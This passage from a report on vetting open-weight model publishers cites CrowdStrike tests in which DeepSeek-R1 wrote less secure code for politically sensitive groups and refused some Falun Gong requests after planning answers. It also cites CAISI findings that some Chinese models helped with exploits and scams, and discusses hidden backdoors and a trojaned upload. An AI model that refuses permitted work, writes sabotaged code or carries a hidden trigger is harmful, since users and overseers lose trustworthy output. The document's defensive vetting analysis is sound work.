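Lawfare puts the ordinary rate for a Western open model in the same tests at 16%, so a standard security benchmark would have shown little wrong with DeepSeek-R1. The problems appeared with topics that are politically sensitive in China. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, so the refusals can't have come from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

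The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each, so the result compares about 68 flawed answers with about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly 3 of every 100 comparisons, and CrowdStrike could make 120. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

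CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political rules taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the problem, and a company using the model would have been exposed whether it trusted DeepSeek's competence or its good faith.

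Government test results for other established publishers are mixed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten longer tasks that asked it to develop an exploit. But none of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

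In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese. A company that tests only in English could miss much of this censorship. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that CAISI found one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

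Security scores can also conflict. In July 2026 the security company F5 rated models' resistance to manipulation. F5's *Chinese open-weight AI models* gives GLM-5.2 46.58 points, compared with 81.13 for a large Qwen model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. CAISI, however, had found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models it evaluated. The two organisations used different attacks and compared different sets of models, so both may be right. But a company that admitted publishers based on one score could accept or refuse Z.ai depending on which test it used.

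Some alleged misconduct has little to do with the safety of a download. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training on huge numbers of answers extracted from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). All but StepFun are on Exoscale's list. If true, the accusation is a reason to doubt these companies' honesty, but the harm was to American laboratories, not to the people who download the models.

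### Should a publisher's country count?

Several governments restrict models by publisher or by country. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Texas, New York and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from state devices by February 2025. It also reports that legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed rules that would cover other Chinese models as well. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek, but private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

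A general ban would be much harder to enforce. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that anyone can download and keep the weights. The administration was reportedly considering such a ban in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but there was still no blanket ban by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

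The main argument for judging publishers by country is that no test can rule out a hidden backdoor, so it matters who could order a publisher to add one. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and warns that their models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Delay can also be expensive. The committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 until Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme.

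Export restrictions could also stop a company from getting new versions of a model, though it could keep using a copy it already had. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

One argument against restricting models by country is that it would exclude widely used ones. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, ahead of American models with 15.8%. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market. Country is also a poor guide to quality, since Qwen and GLM-5.2, both Chinese, are nearly 35 points apart in F5's ratings. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports a different objection from China's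 foreign ministry, which accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security.

Some of the concern about DeepSeek doesn't apply to downloaded weights. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers because of data collection and possible leaks. Those are good reasons to avoid an app that sends conversations to the company's servers. But weights running on a hospital's own server, behind a firewall that blocks outgoing connections, send nothing to DeepSeek.

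A model's country of origin can also be unclear. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. Comparing weights would reveal that it descends from Llama, yet CrowdStrike found that it often showed even more extreme political biases than R1. Anyone could make a similar model and upload it from an account in any country. The House committees acknowledge the problem, warning that people can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin.

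Country of origin seems a reasonable criterion for an agency that handles state secrets, because a hostile government would have a strong motive to target that agency. The criterion is weak for a company that wants to sort invoices on an isolated server. That company would learn more by testing the model on its own invoices, including some that mention sensitive places or groups.

### Copies and derivatives

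Trust in a publisher doesn't extend to strangers' versions of its work. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, for example, cover the 8-bit version that it ran, not somebody else's 4-bit or uncensored copy. An approved publisher may also upload other people's work. If a company approves a repackager's whole account, it also admits copies of models by publishers that the company has never considered or has refused. Approval to convert files is based on the repackager's care and honesty in converting them, not on who trained the originals.

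A company could therefore keep separate lists of approved model makers and packagers, and accept a quantised copy only if the original's maker and the copy's packager are both approved. An approved packager's copy of a Qwen model would then pass if Alibaba was an approved maker, but its copy of a fine-tune from an unknown maker would not. The rule relies on packagers to name the original correctly, so a company should check that a packager does this before approving it.

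Comparing copies from several packagers is of limited use for detecting tampering. Wang and Buyya found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model with the same quantisation settings, and in 724 of them (98.1%) the publishers shared no identical files. Most of these differences are probably innocent. In 23 pairs of files examined more closely, the publishers had used different data, or none, to decide which weights needed the most precision. The typical pair still shared 81% of its comparable bytes. A copy that differs far more than that deserves investigation, but a close match doesn't prove that a copy is clean, since an attacker may need to change only a few neurons.

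### A test for admitting publishers

An allowlist is easier to defend if the company judges every publisher by the same criteria. Size shouldn't be one of them, and small publishers can also provide most of the useful evidence.

| Criterion | What the company examines | What a small publisher can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the publisher's own website links to the account, and who can upload to it | A link from a university page or an established code project |
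| Record | Earlier models, and whether outside tests agreed with the model cards | One or two models that others have tested |
| Signing | Whether signatures cover every file, including the chat template | Signatures made with a free service such as Sigstore |
| Response to reports | How quickly the publisher answered and fixed past problems | Replies to questions on the model's page |
| Disclosure of training | The exact base model, the data and the training method, with safety results before and after | A full account of a small training run |

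A company should require evidence of a publisher's identity, because the other evidence is worthless if it belongs to somebody else. It should also require a way to report faults. It can't require signing yet, because so few publishers sign their files, but it can record the hashes of unsigned files itself.

Disclosure requirements need to be realistic. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. A company that insisted on public data would rule out models that account for most downloads, including many from large laboratories. It could instead ask for the name of the base model, a general description of the data and the results of safety tests. A volunteer who fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples may be able to describe the data more fully than a company that trained a model on much of the internet.

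Approval can be limited. A doctoral student with one good paper and one upload might pass on identity and disclosure but have almost no record, so the company could approve only one revision. DeepSeek would do well on identity and record, but CrowdStrike's findings would justify extra tests before anyone used DeepSeek's models to write code for a human rights group. Mir2k's account was four days old when its trojan became active, and it would have failed on identity and record before anyone opened a file.

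Approvals should also expire. Each one needs a review date and a named person responsible for it. The company should suspend a publisher before that date if the account changes hands, a serious report goes unanswered, or files change without explanation, and should then review the copies of that publisher's models already in use.
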